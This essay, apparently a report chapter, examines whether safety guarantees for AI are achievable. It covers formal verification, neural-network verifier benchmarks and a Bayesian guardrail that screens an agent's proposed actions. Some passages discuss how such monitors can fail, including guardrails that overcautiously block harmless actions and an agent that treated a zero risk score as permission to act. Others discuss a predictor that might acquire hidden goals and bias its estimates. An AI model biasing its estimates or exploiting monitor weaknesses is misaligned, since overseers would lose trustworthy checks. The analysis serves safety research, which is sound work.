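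Many of the companion report's other recommendations would be good candidates for proof. It recommends permission checks before an agent uses a tool, limits on how many other agents it can start, and off-switches that the agent cannot tamper with. Each is ordinary software with a fairly short specification. "No agent can start more than ten others" is about as easy to state as the monthly spending limit. The companion report treats these mechanisms as good engineering practice and never suggests proving that they work.

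### Why the text may have changed

The central verdict, that strong assurance about frontier systems is impossible with current techniques, is nearly word for word the same in both editions. The more modest wording in 2026 and the new line about methods that are not common or practical could mean that the contributors lost confidence in formal methods after 2025. But the new line also follows a template. Most subsections in the first four chapters of the 2026 edition open with short notes on updates, advantages and challenges, and the notes on neighbouring methods are at least as critical: red teams "sometimes fail to identify vulnerabilities", and the practical value of interpretability is unclear.

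Some of the edits could be corrections rather than signs of less hope about formal methods. The sentence about a 100% guarantee was easy to misread, and "specific safety-related properties" better describes what a proof about scaffolding would show than "precise specifications" does.

Saving space is a weaker explanation, because the main text grew from 29 pages to 42, not counting the companion report. The revision did cut other material, though. Model organisms and model editing lost their own subsections, and a paragraph was removed on corrigibility, research that aims to make AI systems accept correction or shutdown. The 2025 edition also repeated itself in places. Its verification section already counted safe-by-design approaches among its methods, and both sections cited *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Merging them was reasonable, even if the merger went further than necessary.

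The best-supported explanation is that attention shifted towards agents and misuse. Casper and Mindermann write that they updated the main report in response to the spread of autonomous agents and the growth of misuse and incidents. The new subsections, one each on models with published parameters, agents, and interactions between agents, fit this explanation. The shift explains the lost space better than the missing connection. Scaffolding and containment matter most for agents, so greater interest in agents is a reason to write more about proving properties of that software.

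The people involved also changed. Tegmark, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was a writing coordinator for the 2025 edition but only a member of the steering committee in 2026. David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, is listed as a contributor in 2025 but not in 2026. Neither edition records who proposed which change, so the evidence that these departures affected the text is circumstantial. But in a document with more than 100 contributors, a few committed people can make a large difference to a two-paragraph passage.

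New research seems to have played little part in the revision. The 2026 section cites only two works, both from 2024, and its note on updates reports that "research is ongoing". It doesn't mention the results on AI-written proofs that Bursuc and colleagues, including a member of the steering committee, had published ten months earlier.

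## Error bounds for an AI that screens another AI's actions

Both editions of the Consensus also discuss guarantees, more hopefully, in the chapter on control. The discussion is about "non-agentic" AI, which answers questions but has no goals of its own. Developers could use such a system as a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action an AI agent proposes and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Tegmark and colleagues name one candidate, a "Scientist AI", which would estimate the probability that an action violates "any plausible interpretation" of the safety specifications. They write that certain approaches "could guarantee that unsafe actions will be identified, with quantitative error bounds".

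In 2026, Casper and Mindermann weakened much of the wording on formal verification but kept that sentence unchanged. They added "it is possible that" to the sentence before it.

### Checking one action at a time

The verification section covers whether a whole system meets its specification. A guardrail checks only one proposed action in one situation, so it doesn't require proving anything about the agent.

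For the error bounds, both editions cite *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a Scientist AI with two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It presents its case "without using any equations", but the mathematics is in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024).

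The 2024 paper calls its method run-time verification and uses the three components of guaranteed safe AI. The Consensus therefore separates the two passages more by when the check takes place than by the kind of mathematics. The argument for checking at run time is that a system has an astronomical number of possible inputs, while checking the safety of one answer may be manageable.

The mathematics bounds the probability that an action causes harm. "Unsafe actions" in the Consensus can therefore only mean actions whose risk exceeds a chosen limit, and the guardrail has a small probability of missing even those.

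### A vote among theories

A theory, in this setting, is an account of how the world works that gives a probability to every observation and to the harm from every action. The guardrail starts with a prior weight for each theory and updates the weights as data arrive. By Bayes' rule, the new weight, called the posterior, is proportional to the prior weight times the probability that the theory gave to the data:

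P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory).

For example, an agent that looks after a hospital's computers might propose installing an update. Harm here means doctors lose access to patient records for more than an hour, and the hospital accepts a risk of at most 5%. The guardrail evaluates three theories.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The update is routine | 0.70 | 0.001 |
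| The update conflicts with an older program on some wards | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| The backup server has stopped working | 0.05 | 0.4 |

The obvious estimate is the weighted average:

0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0257.

That is about 2.6%, so the update would go ahead. But if the backup server has stopped working, the true risk is 40%. Bengio and colleagues compare averaging to a vote in a committee where one unknown member is right about everything but can be outvoted by the others. To be sure of not underestimating the risk, the committee has to follow whichever member predicts the most harm.

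Listening to every member would be too cautious, since somebody can always think of a theory in which the update is a disaster. The 2024 paper therefore drops the least plausible theories. It ranks them from most to least likely and keeps the nth theory if

P(n) ≥ α × [P(1) + P(2) + … + P(n)],

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The cautious estimate is the highest chance of harm among the theories that remain. The first theory always stays. The second stays if 0.25 ≥ α × 0.95, which means that α is at most about 0.263, and the third stays if α is at most 0.05.

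| α | Theories kept | Cautious estimate | Decision with a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | All three | 40% | Block |
| Above 0.05, up to 0.263 | First two | 2% | Allow |
| Above 0.263 | First only | 0.1% | Allow |

Keeping the third theory raises the estimate twentyfold and reverses the decision, although the theory has only a twentieth of the weight.

The hospital can change the result by gathering evidence. Say an engineer tests the backup server and it responds normally, which would happen 10% of the time under the third theory and 99% of the time under the other two. The third theory's weight falls to

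0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.005.

With α at 0.01, the rule now drops it, the cautious estimate falls to 2%, and the update can go ahead.

### When the estimate covers the true risk

How small does α have to be? Bengio and colleagues prove that the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

α < δ × P(true theory).

P(true theory) is the weight that the true theory had before any data arrived. The same δ covers every action at every moment, so the chance that the bound ever fails does not grow with the number of decisions.

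If the guardrail began with equal weights of one third and the hospital wants δ to be 5%, α must be below about 0.017. With that α, the guardrail keeps the third theory before the engineer's test and blocks the update. To drop the theory at that stage, the hospital would need an α above 0.05, and so a δ above 15%.

The proof limits how far the true theory can sink through bad luck. Let W be 1 divided by the true theory's current weight. A new observation z multiplies W by m(z)/p(z), where p(z) is the probability that the true theory gave to z and m(z) is the weighted average over all the theories. Since z really does occur with probability p(z), the average multiplier is

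Σ p(z) × m(z)/p(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1.

So W does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a standard result, the probability that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory therefore always keeps at least δ times its original weight. That is more than α, so the rule never drops the true theory, and the highest estimate among the kept theories is at least as high as the true theory's.

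The paper also gives a rule that does not use α, for independent data from the same source. The guardrail selects the theory with the largest product of weight and chance of harm. In the original hospital example, the products are 0.0007, 0.005 and 0.02, so the guardrail selects the third theory and blocks the update. This rule bounds the true risk once there is enough data, but the theorem does not specify how much is enough.

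### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules in a simulated game. In each of 10,000 episodes, an agent had up to 25 turns on a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features, and the agent had to work out which of them affected the average payout, so there were 2^10, or 1,024, possible theories. If a payout went above a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so seeking high payouts conflicted with safety.

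With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail blocked very few actions, and the agent exploded often. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as the plain weighted average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

This result is discouraging for the bound because all 1,024 theories started with equal weight. A guarantee with a δ of 5% needs an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and at that level the guardrail blocks nearly everything. If α is 1/1,024 or more, the theorem gives no guarantee. The guardrail's estimates of danger were too high much more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for the safer arms. For arms with a 50% chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

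The researchers also tried a guardrail that knew the true theory. It still let many episodes end in an explosion when the limit was a 10% risk per action, since 25 actions at that risk give a total risk of about 93%.

### What the bound assumes

The true theory has to be among those the guardrail considers. The 2024 paper illustrates this with a fair coin and a guardrail that considers only two theories: that the coin favours heads, or that it favours tails by the same amount. If the favoured side comes up 70% of the time, ten more heads than tails make the first theory about 4,800 times as likely as the second. A fair coin produces leads of that size quite often, in both directions, so the guardrail would swing forever between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other.

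Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, reply that a Scientist AI would consider every theory that anyone can write in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, with more weight on shorter ones. The true theory is then much more likely to be included, but its starting weight is tiny. If each extra bit of length halves the weight, a theory 100 bits long starts at around 10^-30. The selection rule would then need an even smaller α, and almost any far-fetched theory of disaster could block an action. The 2024 paper lists this kind of overcaution first among its open problems and suggests that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

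The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose needs data that carry information about harm, though not a written definition of it. They leave producing such data to future work. The guardrail can treat different readings of a rule as different theories. "Doctors lose access" might mean one doctor or a whole ward, and the cautious estimate would use whichever plausible reading gives the higher risk. This is an advantage over a single fixed definition, and it also helps when records are unreliable. As long as an incident log is accurate, its data cannot separate the theory "harm is an outage" from "harm is an outage that somebody logged", but the guardrail keeps both if α is small enough.

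In the 2026 paper, designers choose which event counts as harmful. Bengio and colleagues admit that choosing one well enough to withstand pressure from a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They say the choice need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, not the training. But the hospital depends on the guardrail, which could approve an update that leaks patient records if the designers had not counted a leak as harm.

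Finally, a neural network has to approximate the posterior, because nobody can calculate it for a realistic number of theories. The slot machine example had only 1,024 theories, few enough to handle directly. A small approximation error can let a risky action through. In the hospital example, suppose α is 0.01 and the network gives the theory that the backup server is broken a weight of 0.005 instead of the correct 0.05. The rule drops that theory and the update goes ahead, although with the correct weight the rule would have put the risk at 40%. Bengio and colleagues list correcting such errors as another open problem, and note that finding the right set of theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

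Supporters expect the errors to shrink as computing power grows, because the posterior is the single best solution to the training objective. The 2026 paper proves that the network will rarely be confident when the posterior is not, but the proof assumes that the network converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask it. After finite training, the network may still be overconfident about rare questions, which matter a great deal to a guardrail because serious accidents often begin with something unusual.

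### Whether training could produce a dangerous predictor

LawZero, the Montreal organisation developing the Scientist AI, has worked on a different danger, which is that the network might acquire its own goals and bias its estimates to serve them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026) describes a design meant to prevent this.

Bengio and colleagues would first label the training data for their network, which they call the Predictor. They would label only measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and ordinary text as a record that somebody made a claim. The Predictor then has to explain why people, including those who lie or scheme, write what they do, without learning to continue their text as a chatbot does. They also forbid any training signal that depends on what happens after the Predictor gives an answer, so that training doesn't reward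 it for answers that bring about particular outcomes.

The central theorem concerns Predictors that would raise the risk of a chosen harm above a set threshold even with a guardrail in place. It groups possible Predictors into bands by their loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C the most that training can multiply the share in a band. Then

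P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the bound, C × R, is one in a million. The dangerous share is at most C × R in every band, so it can't be higher over all the bands combined.

The bound therefore depends almost entirely on C and R, and the theorem doesn't give a value for either. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they have in mind need many coordinated underestimates, which random errors would almost never produce. If a disaster required 20 independent underestimates with a chance of 1% each, the probability would be 10^-40. As with layered safeguards, the weakest part of this argument is the assumption of independence. For example, a Predictor that overrates one software supplier would underestimate the risk of every update from that supplier. Bengio and colleagues also argue that C is small because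 training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure C.

The theorem is narrower than the Consensus's sentence might suggest. It excludes harm from mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, so it would not cover a simple misjudgement about the backup server. It also doesn't cover the safety of agents that developers build on top of the Predictor, or inputs designed to mislead it. It measures danger by the posterior, not by the true state of the world. The 2024 bound covers the true risk but assumes that the posterior is correct. Neither result bounds the error in a real network's estimate of an action's risk.

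### Objections and replies

One worry about the Predictor is that a capable system trained to make accurate predictions would learn to steer events, because a world under its control is easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues answer that the data are fixed before training begins. If the Predictor's answers later change the world, the results can enter only a new dataset for a new training run, so steering is not rewarded in the current one. This removes the direct incentive but does not rule out that training produces such behaviour by accident, which is why they need the bound on C.

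Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Publishing a forecast that a bank will probably fail may cause customers to withdraw their money, so a 5% forecast of failure and a 90% forecast could each turn out to be accurate if published. In LawZero's design, code separate from the Predictor chooses between such forecasts using written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm.

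A harder objection is that a network may contain knowledge that never appears in its answers. In this design, the Predictor supports its conclusions with explicit statements and assigns a probability to each, so that people can inspect the reasoning and training can penalise inconsistencies. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, because some of what a network represents may not be expressible in words. They maintain that a hidden goal would still have to produce coordinated errors, so the argument again depends on C and R.

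*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) raises a different kind of objection. It proves that any algorithm which labels every possible agent as safe or unsafe is wrong about at least one of them. The proof constructs an agent that runs the algorithm on itself and then does the opposite of what the label predicts. This rules out a perfect classifier of agents, but not a cautious guardrail for actions. If the algorithm labels that agent unsafe, the agent behaves safely, so the mistake only keeps a harmless agent from being used. A guardrail may make errors of that kind as long as it doesn't make too many.

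Refusing can also cause harm. If the hospital's update repairs a serious security flaw, blocking it leaves the flaw open. The 2026 paper compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, and assumes that withholding is the conservative choice. Bengio and colleagues say that where it isn't, the threshold needs a separate analysis and an agent needs a safe default action.

### From the theory to working guardrails

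Much of the design is still a list of requirements. The 2026 paper states what data labelling has to achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Developers also cannot create the Predictor by converting an existing language model, because the design requires it to be trained only on labelled data from the start. Fine-tuning an existing model in the same way could still provide evidence about whether the approach improves safety and accuracy. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that it will use computing resources donated by the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale.

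Another proposal, *AI Safety* (2026), treats the Predictor as one safeguard among several, connecting its forecasts to independent verification and system-wide operational controls. If an agent proposed a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the patch's consequences, and other parts of the system would check it by other means.

Researchers have tested simpler guardrails that forecast the consequences of an agent's actions without the bounds discussed here, and *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that they do not always help. In one case, an agent was handling an appeal to restore a removed video, and the guardrail returned a risk score of zero for its next step. The agent took this as confirmation that it had met all the procedural conditions for the appeal, and went ahead with its original plan. A more accurate forecast might have helped,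 but the agent had also treated an estimate of risk as permission to act. The hospital's agent could make the same mistake with a valid bound if it took a 2% risk of an outage to mean that someone had authorised the update.

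## Whether guarantees are out of reach for current AI

Both documents conclude that useful guarantees are not possible with current models and methods, but they give only a few sentences of argument. Spelled out, the argument seems to be this:

1. A guarantee that an AI system is safe needs a formal definition of harm.
2. It needs a world model accurate enough to show which actions lead to that harm.
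3. It needs a proof that people or computers can find and check for a system of that size.
4. Nobody has any of these for general-purpose AI.

Overturning the conclusion requires the definition of harm, the world model and the proof together. But many useful guarantees cover something narrower than harm, and some need no world model.

The most detailed case for the premises is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. It criticises *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and *Provably Safe Systems*, a paper in which Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that people can control very capable AI only through proof. Dickson first points out that no manufacturer sells a drone with a proof that it cannot crash, or a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it cannot make smallpox. He argues that such proofs would be worth so much money that several would already exist if they were remotely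 practical.

In a comment on Dickson's essay, Omohundro accepts this as some evidence of difficulty. He expects this to change because AI will make proofs much easier to produce and attacks much more dangerous. That is a reasonable answer for software, where the main obstacle has been the labour of writing proofs, but a weaker one for drones, because nobody knows how to list everything that could make one crash.

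### Defining harm

A programmer can state, and often prove, that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. Another commenter on the essay, who likes such proofs, describes a case where they don't work. Suppose a program sends requests to internet databases, and one version of the database software has an undiscovered fault that a certain sequence of ordinary requests triggers. To prove that the program never triggers the fault, the programmer would have to specify that it breaks nothing elsewhere, which means listing all the ways other people's systems can go wrong. Banning all contact with other systems is easy to specify but makes the program useless.

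The commenter concludes that engineers could plausibly prove software secure against attack, but that proving that it is no threat to anything else is "another matter entirely". This example involves only software, which an expert could in principle inspect down to the last bit. Dickson's example of misinformation is harder. A genuine photograph can mislead when somebody posts it out of context, so no definition based only on the content of a chatbot's answers would identify the harmful ones.

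Omohundro proposes proving properties of the target of an attack instead of the attacker. The owners of a database, for example, would design it so that no sequence of requests could corrupt its records. They can specify this because it concerns their own system, and the proof would protect them from every AI system and human hacker. He wants the same for cryptography, computer hardware and even "social mechanisms", which should resist manipulation. The idea works well for databases and cryptographic keys, but it does much less to protect people from misinformation, because nobody can redesign people to meet a specification.

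A third commenter objects that a hostile AI system could build its own facilities underground or in space, where protected infrastructure would not stop it. Omohundro agrees this could be a huge problem. He hopes networks of trusted sensors could expose hidden systems without revealing anything else, but admits he does not yet understand the dynamics well.

The premise about definitions therefore holds for harm in general but not for many particular harms, such as overspending or a leaked key, which a developer can define in a line or two.

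### Modelling the world

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Dickson explains that this guaranteed the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but the guarantee did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the rover's computer. He cites an analysis in which about half of all Mars missions failed and software accounted for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

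Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, Dickson thinks scientists would have to simulate the virus inside a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading group simulated 20 minutes of the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about the body's initial state. Researchers at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped a fragment of brain tissue, about one-millionth of a whole brain. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, similarly suggests that such proofs would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

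A commenter who defends the proposals replies that nobody made the claim Dickson attacks. The proposal was for DNA synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". Such a machine could compare every order with a list of forbidden sequences. The proof would cover the comparison and the machine's electronics, so it would not require simulating a human body. This is a good reply, but the narrower guarantee would not stop a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list. The manufacturer could also block sequences that resemble those on the list, which would catch more pathogens but turn away more legitimate customers.

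A similar reply deals with part of the objection about starting conditions. Ammann's defence of guaranteed safe AI relies on models that are true without being exact, and such models often need little data. If a synthesiser holds at most five grams of raw material, it can produce at most five grams of anything before somebody refills it, whatever the state of the people nearby. But such a limit is useful only when the harm depends on a quantity that engineers can limit, and nobody has found such a quantity for the effect of a persuasive argument.

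Omohundro goes further and argues that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary human experience. Engineers have models of fluids, materials and machines that they can connect to that theory, and some scientists are translating such models into Lean. Another commenter argued that a person who knew only the fundamental theory could never work out how water freezes under pressure, because the approximations that link one level of description to the next depend on experiments. A third disagreed and thought that a computer with unlimited power could calculate the freezing point, but probably agreed that formal verification would not work this way.

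Even if Omohundro is right about the fundamental laws, that may not help a verifier, which needs a model that a real computer can use. Bridge builders can make a cautious model of a bridge without particle physics by measuring the strength of steel and adding a safety margin. There is no comparable way to model a patient who reads a chatbot's medical advice.

### How a verifier bounds a network's outputs

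Some properties concern only a network's inputs and outputs, so engineers can state them precisely without a world model. The only question is whether anyone can prove that a large network has them.

Take a tiny network that keeps a car in its lane. Its input x is the car's distance from the centre of the lane in metres, negative to the left and positive to the right. Its output y is the strength of the steering correction. It has two neurons:

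h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)
y = h₁ + h₂

The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5 while x is between −1 and 1.

The simplest method computes the range of possible values at each step of the network. If x is between −1 and 1, then h₁ and h₂ are each between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because it includes the impossible case of a car that is one metre to the right and one metre to the left at the same time.

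One remedy is to split the range. If x is 0 or more, h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is 0 or less, h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1. The specification therefore holds over the whole range. Researchers call this branch and bound, because the verifier keeps dividing the problem until it can bound every piece.

Another remedy is to put a straight line above each neuron. For every x between −1 and 1,

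max(0, x) ≤ (x + 1)/2
max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 1, because the x terms cancel. The lines express both neurons in terms of the same x, so the verifier needs no splitting. If the limit were 0.8 instead of 1.5, no method could prove it, and the verifier would return a counterexample such as x = 0.9.

The best verifiers combine the two remedies and run thousands of pieces in parallel on graphics chips. Splitting can take a lot of computation. Each neuron of this kind is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations. Verifiers can still handle such networks because a good bound can rule out an enormous number of combinations at once.

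### What the verifiers can handle

Researchers compare these tools every year at a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182.

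That percentage flatters the field somewhat, because 1,080 of the problems came from a single set of very small networks. If the winner settled all of those, as it had the year before, its share of the rest was 91%. The results for 2025, from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, show how its success varied:

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier had to prove | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
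|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Everything in a region of similar sentences gets the right label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Slight changes to every pixel do not change the label | 125 of 200 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of image | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same | 129 of 200 |
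| VGG-16, a well-known image classifier | 138 million | Changes to some or all pixels do not change the label | 18 of 18 |

Network size is only one of the things that affect how hard verification is. The aircraft networks have 300 neurons each. Their original verification took days for some properties, and a few runs never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 properties with a limit of under two minutes for each. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but it has only 18 problems, and some change only a single pixel. The transformers are tiny, but α,β-CROWN still failed on more than a third of their problems.

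Transformers deserve the most attention because language models are transformers. The α,β-CROWN team supplied the competition's transformers. It kept them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify, and it replaced one standard component. These networks mislabel about four in ten unaltered images. The team also removed the easy problems, so the 63% success rate is lower than it would have been on a random sample. But a language model with a trillion parameters is over 7,000 times as large as VGG-16, and the gap between it and these transformers is even greater.

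Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this usually reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained this way. When each pixel could change by under 1% of the brightness scale, one network labelled 84% of unaltered test images correctly and was provably correct under every allowed change for 66%. With changes of up to about 3%, the figures for another network of the same design were 57% and 35%. Across six such networks, the verifier ran out of time on about 5% of 60,000 images, even with more than 15 minutes for each.

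The verifiers themselves can be wrong. In one set of 50 problems in 2025, every property had a hidden counterexample, but one tool reported 12 proofs and another 18. The set's designers regard such reports as probable bugs. A tool called SobolBox samples inputs and searches near the extremes, and its developer acknowledges that its claims of safety are not proofs. The organisers counted either 55 or 437 wrong results from it, depending on how strictly they checked counterexamples. Rounding can also make the same network give slightly different outputs on different hardware. If the output is 0.9999999 on one chip and 1.0000001 on another, the network meets a limit of 1 only on the first.

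The organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. This would reduce the need to trust a large and complicated verifier, but it would not make verifiers faster on large networks.

### Certified robustness for language

A network is certifiably robust if someone has proved that its answer stays the same for every input in a stated range, as in the stop sign example. Text has no pixels to vary, so Marco Casadio and three colleagues, whose sentence classifiers appear in the table, had to define the range differently.

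The designers began with questions that a safe chatbot should recognise, such as a user asking whether it is a robot. They note that European law requires chatbots to disclose this. They made new versions of each question by adding typing errors, changing words and having a language model rephrase it. Another language model turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, a point in 30-dimensional space. They drew the smallest box that contained those points, and the verifier had to prove that a small network gave the right label everywhere in the box.

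In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 boxes and refuted it for 647. A refutation may not matter, because most points in a box correspond to no sentence anyone would write. A proof may not help much either, since a rewording of the question can fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers or the chatbot that answers. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger models. That would give a guarantee about one layer of protection, but only against wordings whose points fall inside the boxes.

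Two of the competing tools, NNV and n2v, can handle larger networks by running them on many sample inputs and calculating a range that contains the output with a stated probability. This method only requires running the network, so developers could in principle apply it to a very large one. Like the drug pump's trial, it covers only inputs that resemble the samples, so it gives little protection against attackers.

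The team behind another tool, NeuralSAT, has begun work on verifying large GPT models, but even a fast verifier would need a property to check.

### AI systems that prove theorems

AI systems made great progress in mathematics during 2026. In May, Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* reported that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had settled nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and written every proof in Lean. In June, an OpenAI employee steered the company's new model Sol to a complete formal proof of another result related to Erdős's work. According to *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the model wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, including proofs of some very hard theorems in number theory, whose formalisation had "seemed like a fantasy" in 2025.

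In July, Fortune (2026) reported the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's view that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. In August, Scott Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* described ten more open problems that an internal OpenAI model had solved. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, together with a version for Lean. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reported the result, along with the opinion of a specialist, Dana Moshkovitz, that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

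Lean also deals with Buzzard's worry about gaps, because it rejects a proof that has one. These results greatly weaken the premise that nobody can find or check the necessary proofs. Omohundro had passed on a forecast that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD, which turned out to be right, or even too cautious. AI is also improving the verifiers. Two people used Anthropic's Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the runner-up at VNN-COMP 2026, in two months. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong results from it.

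But the Unique Games Conjecture had a precise statement long before it had a proof. Nobody has a comparable statement of "this chatbot will not cause serious harm", and a theorem prover cannot begin without one. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but expected it to help much less with modelling and specification, where he saw the greatest difficulties. The mathematical results of 2026 don't contradict that view, but they suggest he was too pessimistic in expecting no major help from AI until superintelligence arrived, at least where engineers already have a specification.

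Unlike most mathematical conjectures, a statement about a trained network also includes the network's parameters. Mathematicians look for a pattern that makes a short proof possible, and a network may not have such a pattern. Somani had to replace part of GPT-2 before proving anything about how the model chose a quotation mark.

The property also has to be true before anyone can prove it. Attackers often get past the safeguards of major models, so the claim that such a model never gives harmful answers is false, and a theorem prover could at best refute it. At VNN-COMP 2026, more than a third of the problems that α,β-CROWN settled ended in a counterexample. Developers could still hope to prove an upper limit on how often a major model fails, but they would need a justified description of what its users and attackers will ask.

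### Matching a proof to a machine

Dickson's last objection would apply even to a flawless proof. A buyer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser has to know that the machine matches the one the proof describes, with no hidden circuits or manufacturing defects. A person who uses a chatbot over the internet can check even less, because the company could run a different model from the one it verified. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require intensive and continuous inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

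Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. A chip could use such a key to sign a statement about which model it is running, and the user's computer would check the signed statement against the model named in the proof. If somebody opened the chip to change the statement, the chip would erase the key and could no longer sign. The user wouldn't have to inspect the data centre but would have to trust whoever made and checked the chip.

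This would replace many inspections of data centres with fewer inspections of chip factories. That is a practical improvement, but its value depends on what anyone has proved about the model.

### Whole models and narrow components

How strong the argument is depends on which system the guarantee covers:

| System | Definition of failure | World model | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that enforces a spending limit | One line | Rules of computer arithmetic | Routine |
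| Collision-avoidance network | Limits on its advice | None, for a claim about the network alone | Under two minutes for each property |
| Image classifier with millions of parameters | Small changes in the pixels change the label | None, for the same reason | Possible for many images but not all |
| DNA synthesiser that refuses listed pathogens | The list | The machine and its software | No known example |
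| Chatbot that never causes serious harm | None | Everyone who might use or read its answers | None |

Guarantees are possible today for the first two systems but not for the chatbot. Without a definition and a world model, a guarantee for the chatbot would be impossible even if proofs took no effort. Faster verifiers could make the most difference for the image classifier, since researchers can already state the property exactly.

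Dickson accepts much of this. He expects verified code to make power plants and water treatment more reliable, and thinks proofs about the approximate models inside self-driving cars could help save thousands of lives. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* also supports using AI to write verified software, but doubts that it can replace work on the safety of general AI. A company that offered only narrow, verified tools would lose customers to one with a more capable general model. To prevent this, Tegmark thinks governments should ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as they ban drugs that lack them, a proposal he makes in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A ban would remove the competitive pressure wherever governments enforced it, but the definition and world model would still be missing.

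It is unclear whether guarantees for whole models will remain out of reach. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the barriers to specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not merely practical. Part of the case is a proof that even simple forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly. This is a serious warning about a general method, but a great many instances of an NP-complete problem can be manageable even if the hardest may be hopeless. For example, one set of VNN-COMP problems consists of logic puzzles from an NP-complete family, rewritten as neural networks, and three tools solved all 100 of them in 2025.

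Omohundro makes a related point about the halting problem, the proof that no program can predict whether every other program will eventually stop. He argues that engineers don't have to verify every possible program because they can design their own to be verifiable. Tegmark draws hope from a binary adder that he and his colleagues extracted from a network and proved correct. He calls it a toy example, and it is weak evidence about systems whose tasks nobody can define, but it does show that it is possible in principle to train a network first and prove something afterwards.

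These replies support research on AI that developers design to be formally verifiable, but they give much less reason to expect guarantees for existing models. If a model has a weakness that makes it violate the specification, no future method can prove that the model meets it until developers change the model.

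## How far the documents show agreement among experts

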